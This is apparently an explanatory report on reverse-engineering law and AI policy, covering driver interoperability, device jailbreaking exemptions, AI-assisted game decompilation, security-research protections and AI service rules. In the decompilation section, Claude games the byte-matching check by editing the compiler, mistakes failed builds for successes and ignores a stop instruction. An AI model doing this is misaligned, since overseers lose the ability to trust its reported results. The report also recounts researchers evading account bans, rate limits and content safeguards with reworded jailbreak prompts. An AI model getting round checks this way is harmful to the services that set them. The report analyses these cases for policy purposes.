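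**Availability.** The developer should look for published documentation and an existing open-source driver, and ask the card's maker for the information. Neither law requires asking, but an unanswered email is easy to get and helps show that the information wasn't available. The developer can also record what the Windows driver sends to the card. In the EU, the developer should do this before decompiling, because decompiling is permitted only if it is indispensable. If the recording doesn't show how the driver recovers from a rare fault, decompiling that part would be easier to justify.

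The developer needs to study only the code that starts the card, sends and receives data, and handles errors. The maker's settings window and update checker are irrelevant to a Linux driver.

The developer can publish the new driver and any notes others need to make it work. The full decompiled listing should stay private because it is a copy of the maker's program. Article 6 also doesn't permit the developer to use what they learned for another purpose, such as designing a copy of the card.

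Some Windows drivers contain a firmware file that they load onto the card at every start. Including that file in the Linux driver would copy the maker's code into the finished product, and the Accolade ruling does not protect that copying. Each user could instead extract the file from their own copy of the Windows driver, although its license may restrict this.

If the license for the driver software prohibits reverse engineering, that term is void in the EU to the extent that it contradicts Article 6 of the Software Directive. In the United States, a developer who clicked "I Agree" could lose a contract case over the same work, even if the copying was fair use.

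The answer would also change if the maker sold faster speeds through a license key and the Linux driver ignored the key. The driver would then have the same problem as bnetd, because people could use it to get something they had not paid for.

An AI model helping with this work would have evidence on some of these conditions, such as which functions the developer asks about and whether the result is a new driver or a lightly edited copy. A request to explain register writes is easy to distinguish from a request to make a license check always succeed.

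### Jailbreaking phones, televisions, voice assistants and routers

Jailbreaking means removing a maker's limits on what software a device can run. Section 1201(f) was written for programmers, so it fits awkwardly when an owner only wants to install someone else's program. The three-year exemptions cover these owners directly. The conditions below come from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*.

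| Device | First exemption | Permitted purpose | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and other portable all-purpose devices | 2010 | Running lawfully obtained software, removing software | The device must be made to run many kinds of programs |
| Smart televisions | 2015 | Running lawfully obtained software | No unauthorized access to other copyrighted works |
| Voice assistants | 2018 | Running lawfully obtained software, removing software | No unauthorized access to other copyrighted works |
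| Routers and dedicated network devices | 2021 | Running lawfully obtained software | No unauthorized access to other copyrighted works, and lawfully owned devices only |

The 2021 rule also let people jailbreak streaming devices such as Apple TV, according to the digital rights group EFF. The limit on access to other works matters most for televisions and streaming devices, because the film industry worries that jailbroken devices will play pirated films. The U.S. Copyright Office expects to renew all four exemptions in 2027.

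The ban on supplying circumvention tools still applies, and it extends to services. This could worry an AI company whose model explains how to unlock a television. As worded, the ban covers services that are primarily designed for circumvention, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for circumvention. A general-purpose model fits none of these descriptions. A product built on such a model and sold as a television unlocker would probably be banned, unless Section 1201(f) exempted it.

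The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects, played a large part in winning the television and router exemptions. One of the projects it supports is OpenWrt, an operating system that replaces a router's original firmware. The group petitioned for the television exemption, and its *Win for Software Freedom on TVs* (2015) reports that the Librarian of Congress granted it over opponents' objections. The group then requested a router exemption.

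The group's written case was mainly that the exemption would give owners access to more software. Many routers accept only firmware that the manufacturer has encrypted or signed, so owners must get past that lock to install OpenWrt and its more than 3,000 add-on packages, which can block ads or limit children's time online. The group also argued that the lock harms security, because it keeps out other people's updates after the manufacturer stops issuing its own. OpenWrt still supported 418 devices that manufacturers had discontinued. The group cited a 2020 survey of 127 router models by Germany's Fraunhofer institute, which found that the devices had gone more than a year without an update on average. Finally, it argued that the exemption would not reduce manufacturers' sales, because nobody buys a router's firmware separately. One Linksys model even stayed on the market unusually long because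 customers liked being able to replace its software.

According to the Software Freedom Conservancy (2021), the Librarian agreed that there were "no viable alternatives to circumvention" for installing free software on these devices. The group applied in August 2026 to renew all its exemptions (Software Freedom Conservancy, *Freedom for Hacking!!1*, 2026).

Unlocking a router can look much like attacking one. In one method that the Software Freedom Conservancy described to the Copyright Office, the owner edits the router's settings file so that a security flaw makes the router run a command at startup. The exemption allows this, but asking an AI for help with it means asking for help exploiting a flaw, which Anthropic's cyber classifiers aim to block by default.

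The risk depends on what access an attacker would need. This method starts from the router's own settings page, so a stranger would normally need the password. A flaw that works over the internet without a password would let a stranger take over every router of the same model, and an AI service would have good reason to refuse to help exploit it, even for someone who owned one. The owner may not need a flaw at all, because some of the routers in the same filing accept new firmware through a recovery mode and others through a cable attached to the circuit board. An AI service could explain either method without giving an intruder a way into anyone else's router.

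## Game preservation and decompilation with AI

Old games often stop working once their makers no longer support them, and people who want to play or archive them may have to reverse engineer the programs to bring them back. AI models now do much of that work.

### How old software stops working

A binary contains instructions for one family of processors, so it can't run directly on new machines once manufacturers stop using that family. *Chromatron*, a puzzle game about mirrors and lasers, ran on Macs with PowerPC chips. Apple replaced those chips with Intel's in 2006 and later switched to its own. An emulator can run the old binary on newer machines, but someone has to write the emulator and keep it working.

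Other games contact the publisher's server at startup to confirm that the copy is genuine. When the publisher closes the server, these games won't start, even for people who still have the disc. In a 2026 petition to the Copyright Office, Dan Elkins wrote that owners of lawfully acquired games continue to lose them this way.

Discs decay, and the machines that read them become hard to find. Van der Sar's *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime* describes petitions from people who want to copy their film discs before the discs deteriorate. The Register of Copyrights has repeatedly declined to recommend exemptions for moving films to newer formats. Downloads are no safer because they depend on a company's servers. When the anime service Funimation closed in 2024, buyers lost the digital copies that had come with their discs. PlayStation has decided to stop selling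 games on disc, which Mir (2026) criticizes in *Sony Nerfs Videogame Ownership* as an attack on ownership.

Campaigners have asked governments to make publishers leave their games playable, so far without success. According to the technology blog Techdirt, the European Commission said in June 2026 that copyright and other intellectual property rules prevented it from imposing such a duty, and it offered to work on a voluntary code instead. A California bill with similar aims passed the State Assembly by 43 votes to 16, then stalled in a Senate committee. For now, it is mostly up to archives and hobbyists to keep games playable after publishers stop supporting them.

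### Rebuilding the source code byte by byte

Hobbyists who restore console games have developed a method called matching decompilation. They write C code and revise it until the compiler the original developers used produces machine code that matches the original byte for byte. Hobbyists have rebuilt the complete source code of *Super Mario 64* and *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* this way, according to gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*.

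The laptop's battery check, which compiled to twenty bytes, shows how the method catches mistakes. If an AI model rebuilding that function misread the wear limit as 501 charges instead of 500, the byte f3, part of the number 499 in the original, would become f4. A program comparing the two files would report the difference.

Matching decompilation suits AI models well because their mistakes tend to look plausible, as in Claude's first port of *Masquerade*. A wrong guess fails within seconds, and the model can try again without a person reading its work.

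The comparison can't check names or comments because they leave no trace in machine code, so a version that mislabeled the battery's maker as its color would match just as well. It is also stricter than a player needs, because code that does the right thing but keeps a number in a different register will fail. No automatic check covers whether the code looks like something a programmer of the period would plausibly have written, which the developer of one of the projects below considers part of a good match (quoted in Willison, 2025).

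### *Snowboard Kids 2*

Chris Lewis started decompiling *Snowboard Kids 2*, a 1999 Nintendo 64 game, in September 2024. He describes his most productive method in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*. A script ran Claude in a loop, unattended, for eight hours or more at a time. Lewis made more progress in three weeks than in the previous three months.

A scoring program chose the easiest remaining function, judging difficulty by features such as the number of instructions and branches. Lewis had fitted the program's weights to a few hundred earlier successes and failures. Claude then tried to write matching C code. It was told to give up after ten attempts without progress, but did not always do so. When a function matched, Claude added it to the project, rebuilt the whole game and saved the result.

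Claude sometimes mistook a failed build for a success. Lewis therefore wrote a build script that compared checksums (short numbers calculated from a file's contents) and, if they differed, printed a message for Claude in capital letters that the build had failed. He found that such defensive tools worked far better than more careful prompts.

From the results with Claude Opus 4.5, Lewis estimated that the model could match about 79 percent of the functions. Lewis announced in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* that every function matched by June 2026. Newer models explain part of the difference. GPT-5.5 in Codex was the most effective model on the last ten functions, which were among the hardest, although Lewis had found Codex disappointing the previous winter. He also thanks four people for their work on those functions and says the community mattered more than any model.

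Lewis recommends GLM, Z.ai's open-weight model family, as the best value for this work. GLM-5.2 did poorly on SRE-Bench, but matching decompilation splits a game into small functions and checks every answer, so a weaker model can be wrong many times and still be useful.

The finished code is still hard to read. Many functions have only generated names, and the graphics and sound remain mostly undeciphered blocks of data. On June 21, Lewis released a version for Linux, Mac and Windows (*Snowboard Kids 2 is Recompiled*, 2026). That release did not strictly require the full decompilation, but readable source code makes it easier to fix bugs and change the game.

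### A Game Boy Advance game at 51 percent

The programmer gambiconf chose to decompile *Klonoa: Empire of Dreams*, released in July 2001, four months after the Game Boy Advance. gambiconf first had to find the compiler used to build the game. Two common ones were ruled out because they came out after the game did. Another, based on the widely used free compiler GCC, reproduced the simplest functions exactly, so the programmer kept it.

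The next problem was finding where each function began. A disassembler detected 93 functions and Ghidra added about 300. Claude Code found more, and after removing false positives, gambiconf had 663. About a fifth were hard to find because the game never calls them directly. It looks up their addresses in a table while it runs. If Claude put a boundary in the wrong place, it created a fragment that no C function could match.

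When Claude got stuck on a function, it sometimes cheated. In one case it changed the compiler so that its code would produce the right bytes. gambiconf accepted the change at first, because a game that early might have been built with an older, unknown version of the compiler. People with more decompilation experience pointed out that the change was unnecessary. A byte-for-byte match is evidence of correct code only if the compiler stays fixed, so a model that can edit the compiler can pass the test with incorrect code.

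By the time of gambiconf's account, the project had matched 51 percent of the game's code, including functions that another hobbyist had decompiled by hand. The rest will be harder because the game's functions are unusually large.

gambiconf also let Claude play the game in a purpose-built emulator to work out what the variables meant. Claude celebrated reaching "COMPLETELY NEW AREA!" when the screen had gone black because the character had died. Later it found a hidden minigame on the screen for deleting saved games, reached by an unlikely combination of buttons, that had gone unnoticed for 25 years. gambiconf assumed that Claude had made it up until the minigame turned out to be real.

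### *Chromatron* on current Macs

Quesma's *I recompiled an old game from WinXP and PowerPC binaries* describes four attempts to revive *Chromatron* in January and February 2026. The developer who revived it had never decompiled anything and cared more about running the game on a current Mac than about recovering the original source. The program was only about 40 kilobytes.

Claude Opus 4.5, using Ghidra, produced a game that almost worked but had invented fonts and text. When the developer asked whether those were in the decompiled code, Claude replied that they were not. A second attempt with a different decompiler put the objects in the right places but could not decode the images. GPT-5.2-Codex then produced the first playable version in sessions of one to two hours that needed little guidance. In mid-February the developer started again with Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded with its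 first approach and took four days to produce the best result.

Because the new program was a rewrite in another language, it could not match the original byte for byte. The developer instead compared screenshots pixel by pixel, since the models tended to mislabel different images as identical. This comparison covers only the captured screens, so a rule that applies only in rare situations could still be wrong.

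### Whether the models refused

None of the three developers reports a refusal in their own project, though the *Chromatron* developer passed on the warning about a friend's flagged account. This is a little reassuring, because all three describe their obstacles in detail. But people who finish a project are more likely to write about it than people who lose their accounts early on. Two of the projects were also complete before Codex users began reporting bans for reverse engineering in October.

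A silent switch to a weaker model would be harder to notice. The *Chromatron* developer was using GPT-5.3-Codex in mid-February, around when a fault silently rerouted some users to GPT-5.2. There is no evidence that this developer was rerouted, but the developer warns that users may be "shadow-redirected".

These projects should pass Anthropic's cyber classifiers because the company excludes game modding from them, and because most of the code in a snowboarding game moves characters and draws scenery. A game with online accounts or copy protection would look more suspicious, even if its owner had the same purpose.

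### What US law lets archives and players do

Preservation has its own exemptions from Section 1201. The conditions below are from the text published by the U.S. Copyright Office.

| Work | Who may break the lock | Permitted purpose | Where people may use the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games that need a login server the publisher has closed | Players | Restoring the game for personal play | Locally, on their own computer or console |
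| The same games | Eligible libraries, archives and museums | Keeping the game playable | On the institution's premises |
| Games that need no server and are no longer reasonably available to buy | Eligible libraries, archives and museums | Keeping the game playable | On the institution's premises |
| Other software that is no longer reasonably available to buy | Eligible libraries, archives and museums | Preserving the software and files that depend on it | On the premises, or remotely for a limited time and for research |

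An eligible institution needs a public service mission, trained staff or volunteers, a lawfully acquired collection and reasonable digital security. It must also open its collection to the public or to outside researchers. A hobbyist who collects encrypted discs does not qualify, but can use the players' exemption for a game whose publisher has closed its login server. That exemption covers only "local" play, so it does not allow rebuilding an online service like the substitute server that Blizzard sued over.

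For a game with no access control, the only legal question is ordinary copyright. Matching decompilation is in a weaker position than Accolade was, although Accolade also started with disassembly. Accolade's finished games contained its own work plus a few bytes the console required, whereas a matching decompilation recreates the whole original program. A hobbyist who publishes the C code may therefore be distributing a copy of that program.

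### The 2024 request for remote access

Under the rule for games, a historian in Ohio must travel to California to study a game held in an archive there, although the archive could let the same historian use an old word processor remotely. The Software Preservation Network, which works with libraries and archives, asked the Copyright Office to remove this difference for out-of-print games. The Video Game History Foundation had supported the request for three years, according to its *Statement on the DMCA 2024 triennial review ruling* (2024).

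Their best-known evidence was the foundation's figure that 87 percent of games released in the United States before 2010 are out of print. TweakTown's *Gamers suffer major blow after US Copyright Office rules against video game* repeats it. The figure shows that researchers usually can't just buy the game they want to study. It is weaker evidence about lost sales, because publishers are most likely to reissue the games that many people want to play.

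The Entertainment Software Association (ESA), which represents the game industry, objected that people would use remote access for fun. infoDOCKET's *U.S. Copyright Office Rejects DMCA Exemption to Support Game Preservation* (2024) describes the fear that archives would become a free "online arcade" and take customers away from reissued classics.

The Register agreed with the ESA in October 2024. According to the legal publisher FindLaw, she gave three main reasons:

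- The petitioners' proposed safeguards against recreational use were not specific enough to prevent harm to the market.
- The petitioners had not shown that letting several people use a game remotely at the same time was likely to be fair use.
- There was evidence of a "substantial market" for classic games, and the petitioners conceded that the industry had been making more effort to reissue them.

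Her point about safeguards is the strongest, since an archive that lets anyone log in and play would compete with a publisher selling the same game. A future request could address it by limiting access to named researchers with a stated project and making their sessions expire. The market argument is weaker because the request covered only games that nobody was selling, so the argument relies on the chance that a publisher will reissue a particular game later.

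The Register slightly relaxed the rule for other software. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) clarifies that an institution may give remote access to as many people at once as it has lawful copies, so an archive with five copies of an old spreadsheet program can serve five researchers at a time.

The industry's trade group, the Entertainment Software Association, welcomed the decision, saying in its *ESA Statement on the U.S. Copyright Office’s Triennial Rulemaking on Section 1201* (2024) that it confirmed the current level of preservation "is appropriate". According to PC Gamer's *US copyright law forces researchers to explore extra-legal methods for game preservation*, the Video Game History Foundation replied that the industry's position pushes researchers toward "extra-legal methods". Historians who can't visit an archive can find many old games on pirate sites,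 which pay publishers nothing and may alter the files.

### Games in the 2026–27 proceeding

The U.S. Copyright Office opened ten classes of new or expanded exemptions for comment in October 2026, two of which concern video games. The 2024 decision gives supporters a good idea of what the Register will want to see.

The Office expects to renew the existing preservation exemptions, so unless the Librarian adopts something broader, archives will still have to keep their games on the premises until October 2030.

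### Pirated copies and cheating tools

Game companies worry that people use the same skills to make pirated copies and cheating software. They use the word "piracy" broadly. In 2026, an ESA lobbyist opposing the California bill called privately hosted *Minecraft* servers illegal piracy, according to Techdirt, which disputes the claim.

Pirating an old console game only requires copying the game file and running it in an emulator. Matching decompilation takes months and gives a pirate less. Neither Lewis's project nor gambiconf's includes the original artwork, music or machine code, so anyone who wants the complete game still needs a copy of the original.

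Recent games are different, because the need for reverse engineering can be the main obstacle to copying them. Publishers protect new releases with software that checks for a valid license, and removing it takes skill. An AI model that did this reliably could cost publishers sales in the weeks when a game earns the most. In the United States, supplying a tool to remove the check could also violate Section 1201.

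These harms are real, and an AI company could refuse to help with them on copyright grounds. But removing a license check only lets a pirate play a game for free. It doesn't give them access to anyone else's computer. The industry's 2024 objection to remote access was also about sales. Restricting decompilation as a cyber risk would therefore do little for security and would mostly affect people like Lewis.

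Most cheating is similar. A player who finds the number of lives in memory and changes it affects no one else in a single-player game, but spoils the match for others in an online one. Anthropic's decision to leave cheating out of its cyber classifiers is reasonable in both cases.

The exceptions involve other people's machines. A flaw in how an online game handles messages might let one player run code on another's computer, and a working exploit for it would be an ordinary cyberattack. Anti-cheat programs also need care, since many run with the highest privileges on a player's computer. A method for hiding a cheat from one could help malware hide from antivirus software, and a flaw in one could give an attacker control of the machine.

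None of this applies to a 1999 snowboarding game on a cartridge. It would apply to some of the work on a decompiled online shooter that people still play. Asking a model to rebuild the function that draws the scoreboard carries no such risk, but a service would have good reason to treat a request to find a message that crashes other players' games like any other search for a remotely exploitable flaw.

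## Legal protection for good-faith security research

A game publisher can't fix a flaw that lets a message crash other players' games until someone finds it. People who look for such flaws to get them fixed do much of what intruders do. Lawmakers have been trying for about two decades to protect these people without also protecting intruders.

### The US definition and how it loosened

Under the US exemption from Section 1201, a researcher may bypass a program's access controls "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw. The device must be lawfully acquired or, if the program runs on someone else's computer, the owner or operator must have authorized the research. The work must take place in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The results must be used "primarily" to promote the security or safety of that class of device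 or its users, and the researcher may not use or keep them in a way that helps anyone infringe copyright.

Earlier versions were much narrower. Congressional Research Service's *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act* lists a 2006 exemption that covered only security flaws in works distributed on compact discs. In 2005, a researcher had found that some Sony BMG music discs secretly installed copy-protection software that exposed buyers' computers to attack.

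A general exemption for software followed in 2015, with three restrictions that researchers disliked. The table follows them through the next two rulemakings.

| Rule | Which machines | Test environment | Breaking another law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Consumer devices, land vehicles and some medical implants | "Controlled", and designed to avoid harm | Forfeits the exemption |
| 2018 | Any lawfully acquired device, or any system whose owner or operator agrees | Designed to avoid harm | Forfeits the exemption |
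| 2021 | As in 2018 | As in 2018 | Leaves the exemption intact, but the other law still applies |

Suppose a researcher buys a used heating controller from an office building and breaks the encryption on its firmware to look for a built-in password. In 2017 this would have violated Section 1201, because the exemption for security research covered only consumer devices, vehicles and medical implants. Since 2018 the exemption has covered the controller because the researcher owns it. If the researcher also tested the controller's wireless link on a radio frequency that requires a license, without one, the researcher would have lost the exemption under the 2018 rule. Since 2021 the researcher would keep the exemption and be liable only for the radio offense.

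The computer scientists Ed Felten and Alex Halderman argued for most of these changes, telling the Copyright Office that ambiguities in the 2015 rule were chilling research. *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, by TLPC, the University of Colorado law clinic that represented them, explains their objection to the word "controlled", which suggested that only laboratory work qualified. Some research needs field conditions that nobody controls. The Librarian of Congress dropped the word, partly so that researchers could test in live environments, according to the security company Rapid7 (2018). Researchers still have to avoid harm, so disabling a car on a public highway would not qualify.

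In 2018, Felten and Halderman argued for removing the condition that research not violate other laws, because researchers can't know every federal and state rule their work might touch. The Acting Register was not persuaded that the condition hindered research, so the condition remained. The Librarian removed it in 2021. The replacement text, which Rapid7 (2021) prints beside the old one, includes the vehicle exemption's warning that other laws still apply. This change is sensible because a minor breach of an unrelated rule no longer becomes a copyright violation as well.

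In August 2026 the security academics Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin asked for the renewal that the Copyright Office now plans to recommend. They swore that software makers had continued to threaten lawsuits against researchers and journalists since the last renewal (Blaze and Bellovin, 2026). One of the two had received such threats over his work on voting machines. They name no companies, so the scale of the problem is unclear, but an exemption gives researchers a defense without preventing anyone from threatening to sue them.

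### The permanent exemption in Section 1201(j)

Congress wrote a permanent exemption for "security testing" into the original 1998 law, but researchers have found the three-year exemption more useful. The permanent exemption, Section 1201(j), covers accessing a computer, system or network with the authorization of its owner or operator, solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw in good faith. The tester must not infringe copyright or break any other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The Librarian dropped the requirement to obey other laws from the three-year exemption in 2021, but only Congress can drop it from the statute.

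Section 1201(j) is also stricter about how the results are used and shared. A court has to consider whether the tester used them solely to promote the security of the computer's owner or operator, or shared them directly with its developer. The owner of the heating controller can presumably authorize the test. But a researcher who warns every building with the same model at a conference, without telling the manufacturer first, may do badly on this factor, since the warning mostly helps other owners. Telling the manufacturer first would improve the researcher's position. The three-year exemption avoids the problem because its test concerns the security of the whole class of devices.

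Section 1201(j) has stricter conditions than the three-year exemptions, but it lets people develop and distribute tools for the sole purpose of the testing it permits. The exemptions cover only the act of breaking a digital lock, so a security firm that wants to give its customers a program for decrypting their own controllers' firmware has to meet Section 1201(j)'s conditions.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

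A researcher who satisfies the copyright rules can still face charges under the CFAA, which prohibits accessing computers without authorization. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline such charges if the evidence shows good-faith security research. The Department took its definition almost directly from the copyright exemption and extended it to online services. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from a system's owner does not qualify. Prosecutors must also consult the Department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge.

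The policy binds only federal prosecutors. State prosecutors can still apply their own hacking laws, and a company can still sue a researcher for damages under the CFAA. Defendants can't enforce the policy in court, because it is internal guidance that creates no legal rights. A researcher who has angered a software maker is often more likely to be sued than prosecuted.

The Justice Department's policy was in place in late 2024, when the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* listed it among researchers' current protections. The article also reported that the Department was exploring similar protection for people who disclose flaws in AI systems. An Attorney General can change the policy without Congress, so anyone relying on it should check the current Justice Manual, the Department's handbook for prosecutors, before starting work.

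### The request to study AI systems

In the 2024 rulemaking, Jonathan Weiss petitioned to extend this kind of protection to research on AI models. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* reports that he sought permission to get past access controls on generative AI platforms to study their biases. Supporters then broadened the request to "trustworthiness" research, including research on discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs. They worried that the security exemption might not cover these subjects, since a model that discriminates against loan applicants does not have a security flaw in the usual sense.

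Supporters of the exemption included HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for reporting flaws, and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for researchers' legal protection. A group of academic researchers also supported it, and the Justice Department and members of Congress sent letters calling for protection. Opponents included the organizations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They feared that an exemption for any device with AI would cover disc players, because manufacturers were adding AI to them.

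The Register addressed that fear by narrowing the request to AI systems that companies run as online services, which were the subject of nearly all the evidence, but she then recommended refusing it. Her recommendation, published by the U.S. Copyright Office, depends on the legal definition of an access control. In ordinary use, such a control must require a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password meets this definition, but most of the obstacles the researchers described do not.

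| Obstacle | How researchers got around it | The Register's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Opened new ones after a ban, or used a colleague's | A login can be an access control, but entering valid credentials does not bypass it |
| Rate limits | Waited between requests, or changed internet addresses | A limit requires users to hold back rather than supply anything, and waiting is closer to obeying it |
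| Content safeguards | Worded prompts so that the model would answer | A nearly endless variety of prompts gets through without any key, and the system appears to process a jailbreak prompt like any other |

The Register thought that the research was valuable and that all four fair use factors would favor the researchers if copyright applied at all. But she concluded that an exemption from Section 1201 would not solve their problem, which came from the companies' control of their own services. For example, one team had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main tests because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts. Midjourney, an image generator, had banned a researcher who was documenting how closely its pictures copied films. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, although Midjourney banned those as well.

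She also warned that an unnecessary exemption could do harm. If the Librarian exempted jailbreak prompts for trustworthiness research, people might conclude that the same prompts were illegal for everyone else.

NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which the Register has to consult, agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but not about every jailbreak. NTIA (2024) supported an exemption and disagreed with her mainly about system prompts, the hidden instructions that a company puts in front of a user's message. A company may train its model not to reveal them, and NTIA considered extracting them with a prompt to be circumvention. The argument has some force, since copyright might protect a long system prompt and the training is meant to keep users from reading it. It fits the statute less well, because an access control is supposed to open for people who have permission,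 and no user has a password that makes the model reveal its instructions.

NTIA would also have dropped the requirement that researchers own the system or have its operator's permission. The Register had "significant reservations" about this change. Earlier exemptions covered devices and works that people had obtained lawfully, while this one would have applied mainly to other companies' servers. She pointed out that heavy testing of an AI model costs its operator money, which could make it harder to offer free or cheap services. As a fallback, NTIA asked her to read the existing security exemption as covering some AI research. She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand it and partly because it requires ownership or permission, which these researchers lacked.

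The Center for Cybersecurity Policy considers the refusal a partial win. If a company threatens to sue a researcher under Section 1201 over a jailbreak prompt, the researcher can cite the Register's reasoning, though a court would not have to follow it. Researchers who must break encryption to study discrimination in an AI system still risk liability, because their purpose is not security.

The decision also matters to anyone who wants to measure how often AI services block harmless reverse engineering. Sending a service hundreds of firmware functions and counting its refusals is unlikely to violate Section 1201, even if the tester rewords the refused requests. The tester could still lose the account unless the company agrees not to close it.

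### Portugal, Germany and the United Kingdom

Portugal has gone further than the United States by changing its criminal law. Decree-Law 125/2025, published on December 4, 2025, added an article on acts that are "not punishable due to public interest in cybersecurity" (Cybersecurity Help, *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research*). The decree-law took effect on April 3, 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues' guide, *New Legal Framework for Cybersecurity*. The new article covers some acts that used to count as illegal access or interception of data, so it can protect a researcher who examines someone else's live system. The US copyright exemption covers such research only with the owner's or operator's permission.

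In return, Portugal attaches more conditions. Researchers must look only for flaws they did not create, and must disclose them properly. They also must not act for economic advantage or violate the protection of personal data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*. The law bans certain methods, including denial-of-service attacks, phishing and password theft. Such a ban is easier to follow than a general instruction to avoid harm, and an outsider can check compliance without knowing the researcher's motives.

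In November 2024, Germany's Justice Ministry published a draft law that would have exempted people from criminal liability if they got into a system to find a flaw and intended to report it to someone able to fix it. The governing coalition broke up that month, and the draft lapsed. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised legal certainty for security researchers in its founding agreement, but that agreement does not itself change the criminal code.

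In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits unauthorized access and has no defense for well-meaning researchers. Security minister Dan Jarvis said in December 2025 that the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers who find and report flaws within certain safeguards. HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* welcomed this together with the Portuguese law. Portugal had already enacted its rule, but a British defense would not help researchers in court until Parliament legislated.

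### What a company can promise

A company can protect researchers sooner than a legislature can, by promising not to take legal action over good-faith research on its own products. HackerOne supplies standard wording for such promises and has added a version for AI research, in which the company agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorized. This helps with the subjects at issue in 2024, because companies' ordinary policies for reporting flaws usually exclude bias and other non-security problems.

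Such a promise binds only the company that makes it. In the rulemaking, HackerOne raised the related problem that a developer may invite people to test its model while a business that runs its own copy does not. If a researcher tests a bank's customer service chatbot that runs on such a copy, the developer's promise does not bind the bank.

Companies also need to promise not to suspend good-faith researchers' accounts, as well as not to sue. An academic paper that supporters cited in the rulemaking noted that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions". A researcher who depends on one company's model for other work may fear suspension more than a lawsuit. A useful promise would also include a contact for researchers whom an automated system bans anyway.

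### What an AI service could check

An AI service, unlike a court, has to decide while the researcher is still working, so it can check only some of the conditions in these laws.

| Condition | What the service could look at | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated target | Whether the user names a device, a file or a live address, and whether the tools are working on the same thing | The user may carry the finding to another target later |
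| Own device | Output from a debugging cable, a memory dump or settings that only an administrator can reach | A thief or an employee without permission would have the same material |
| Test environment | Whether the program runs in an emulator or on an isolated network | An attacker can rehearse there too |
| Banned methods | Whether the request involves phishing, stolen passwords or overloading a server | Some authorized tests use these methods |
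| Motive | Only what the user says | Anyone can say it |
| Later disclosure | Nothing yet | The researcher may not have found a flaw |

The checks work best when the model is acting as an agent, because it has access to its own tool calls. If the owner of the heating controller says it is on a workbench, but the agent is about to connect to a public internet address registered to a hospital, the mismatch is good evidence that something is wrong. A private network address is weaker evidence of innocence, because the intruder at Hugging Face moved through internal clusters, where private addresses are normal.

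A service could also provide the safe environment instead of asking about it, by running the controller's firmware in an emulator with no outside connection. This would satisfy the requirement to avoid harm during the test, but it is stricter than the 2018 rule and would not suit a researcher who needs to observe the controller in a real building.

To assess a person's motive and later disclosure, a service can at most look at their history, as Anthropic does when firms apply for Red Team Access. But newcomers have little history to check, and they can do good-faith research under the US exemption just as professionals can.

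How much evidence of good faith an AI service needs depends on what it is asked to provide. Blaze and Bellovin's petition describes the Voting Village, an event at the hacking conference DEF CON where participants have built working exploits for voting systems that were in use in the United States. Those exploits have led to countermeasures, and the exemption for good-faith security research protects the work even though the same exploits could help someone attack an election. A court can punish a participant who misuses an exploit, but an AI service can't, so the service has good reason to ask for more than a claim of good faith before writing one. It has much less reason to do so when a participant only asks how a voting machine's firmware checks a password.

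## Five ways to write an AI policy on reverse engineering

An AI company has to decide in advance when to ask for proof of good faith and when to simply answer. It can base its policy on the words in a request, the technical step requested, the identity of the person asking, the purpose they state, or the system the answer would affect. Real services combine these approaches, but each fails in different ways, and testing each one alone makes its failures easier to find.

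### The five rules

A vocabulary rule blocks requests that contain words such as "exploit" or "bypass". No large AI company says it uses one, though blocked users often suspect it. The closest thing in use is the topic filter at Anthropic and OpenAI, which is followed by a second check.

A step rule blocks certain kinds of work no matter who asks. Anthropic's default rules for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 mostly take this form. Such rules are easy to write because the security industry already has catalogs of attack techniques, the best known being MITRE ATT&CK. Linder and colleagues show the weakness of relying on a catalog by comparing two requests that ATT&CK puts under the same technique. One is for ways to run a script whenever someone logs into Windows, and the other is to make software load every time a Cisco Meraki network device starts. Their experts rated the Cisco request riskier and much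 rarer among honest users, because administrators routinely set up Windows login scripts.

An identity rule relaxes the limits for people the company has checked, as the access programs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do.

A purpose rule accepts what users say about their work if it meets set conditions, as the exemptions from Section 1201 do. None of the three companies' published rules lets a statement alone switch off a classifier. Anthropic does act on stated purposes when they are malicious, and prohibits such requests even from verified users. A company that wanted to accept good purposes could borrow the format NTIA (2024) proposed for the exemptions, which would divide each exemption into the kind of program, the people who may bypass its access controls and the purposes they may do it for.

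A target-and-output rule permits analysis of any program and blocks answers that would work as an attack on someone else's system. The closest published proposal is the framework by Linder and colleagues, whose experts deliberately ignored stated intent when rating requests. Their scale for how much an answer contributes to an attack suggests where to draw the line. Scanning a private codebase for common flaws makes a minimal contribution, and also writing an exploit makes a meaningful one. If the model then has to find vulnerable machines through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and attack them, it is doing nearly all of the work.

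The framework needs one change to suit reverse engineering. It counts only defense as a benefit, and it would also have to count repair, interoperability and preservation. Its strictest sample policy allows a request only if the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. The framework gives converting a folder of JPG pictures to PNG as an example of negligible defensive benefit, so a service that applied this policy to all its traffic would refuse to convert pictures or port an old game.

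### Six test requests

Each rule faces the same six requests:

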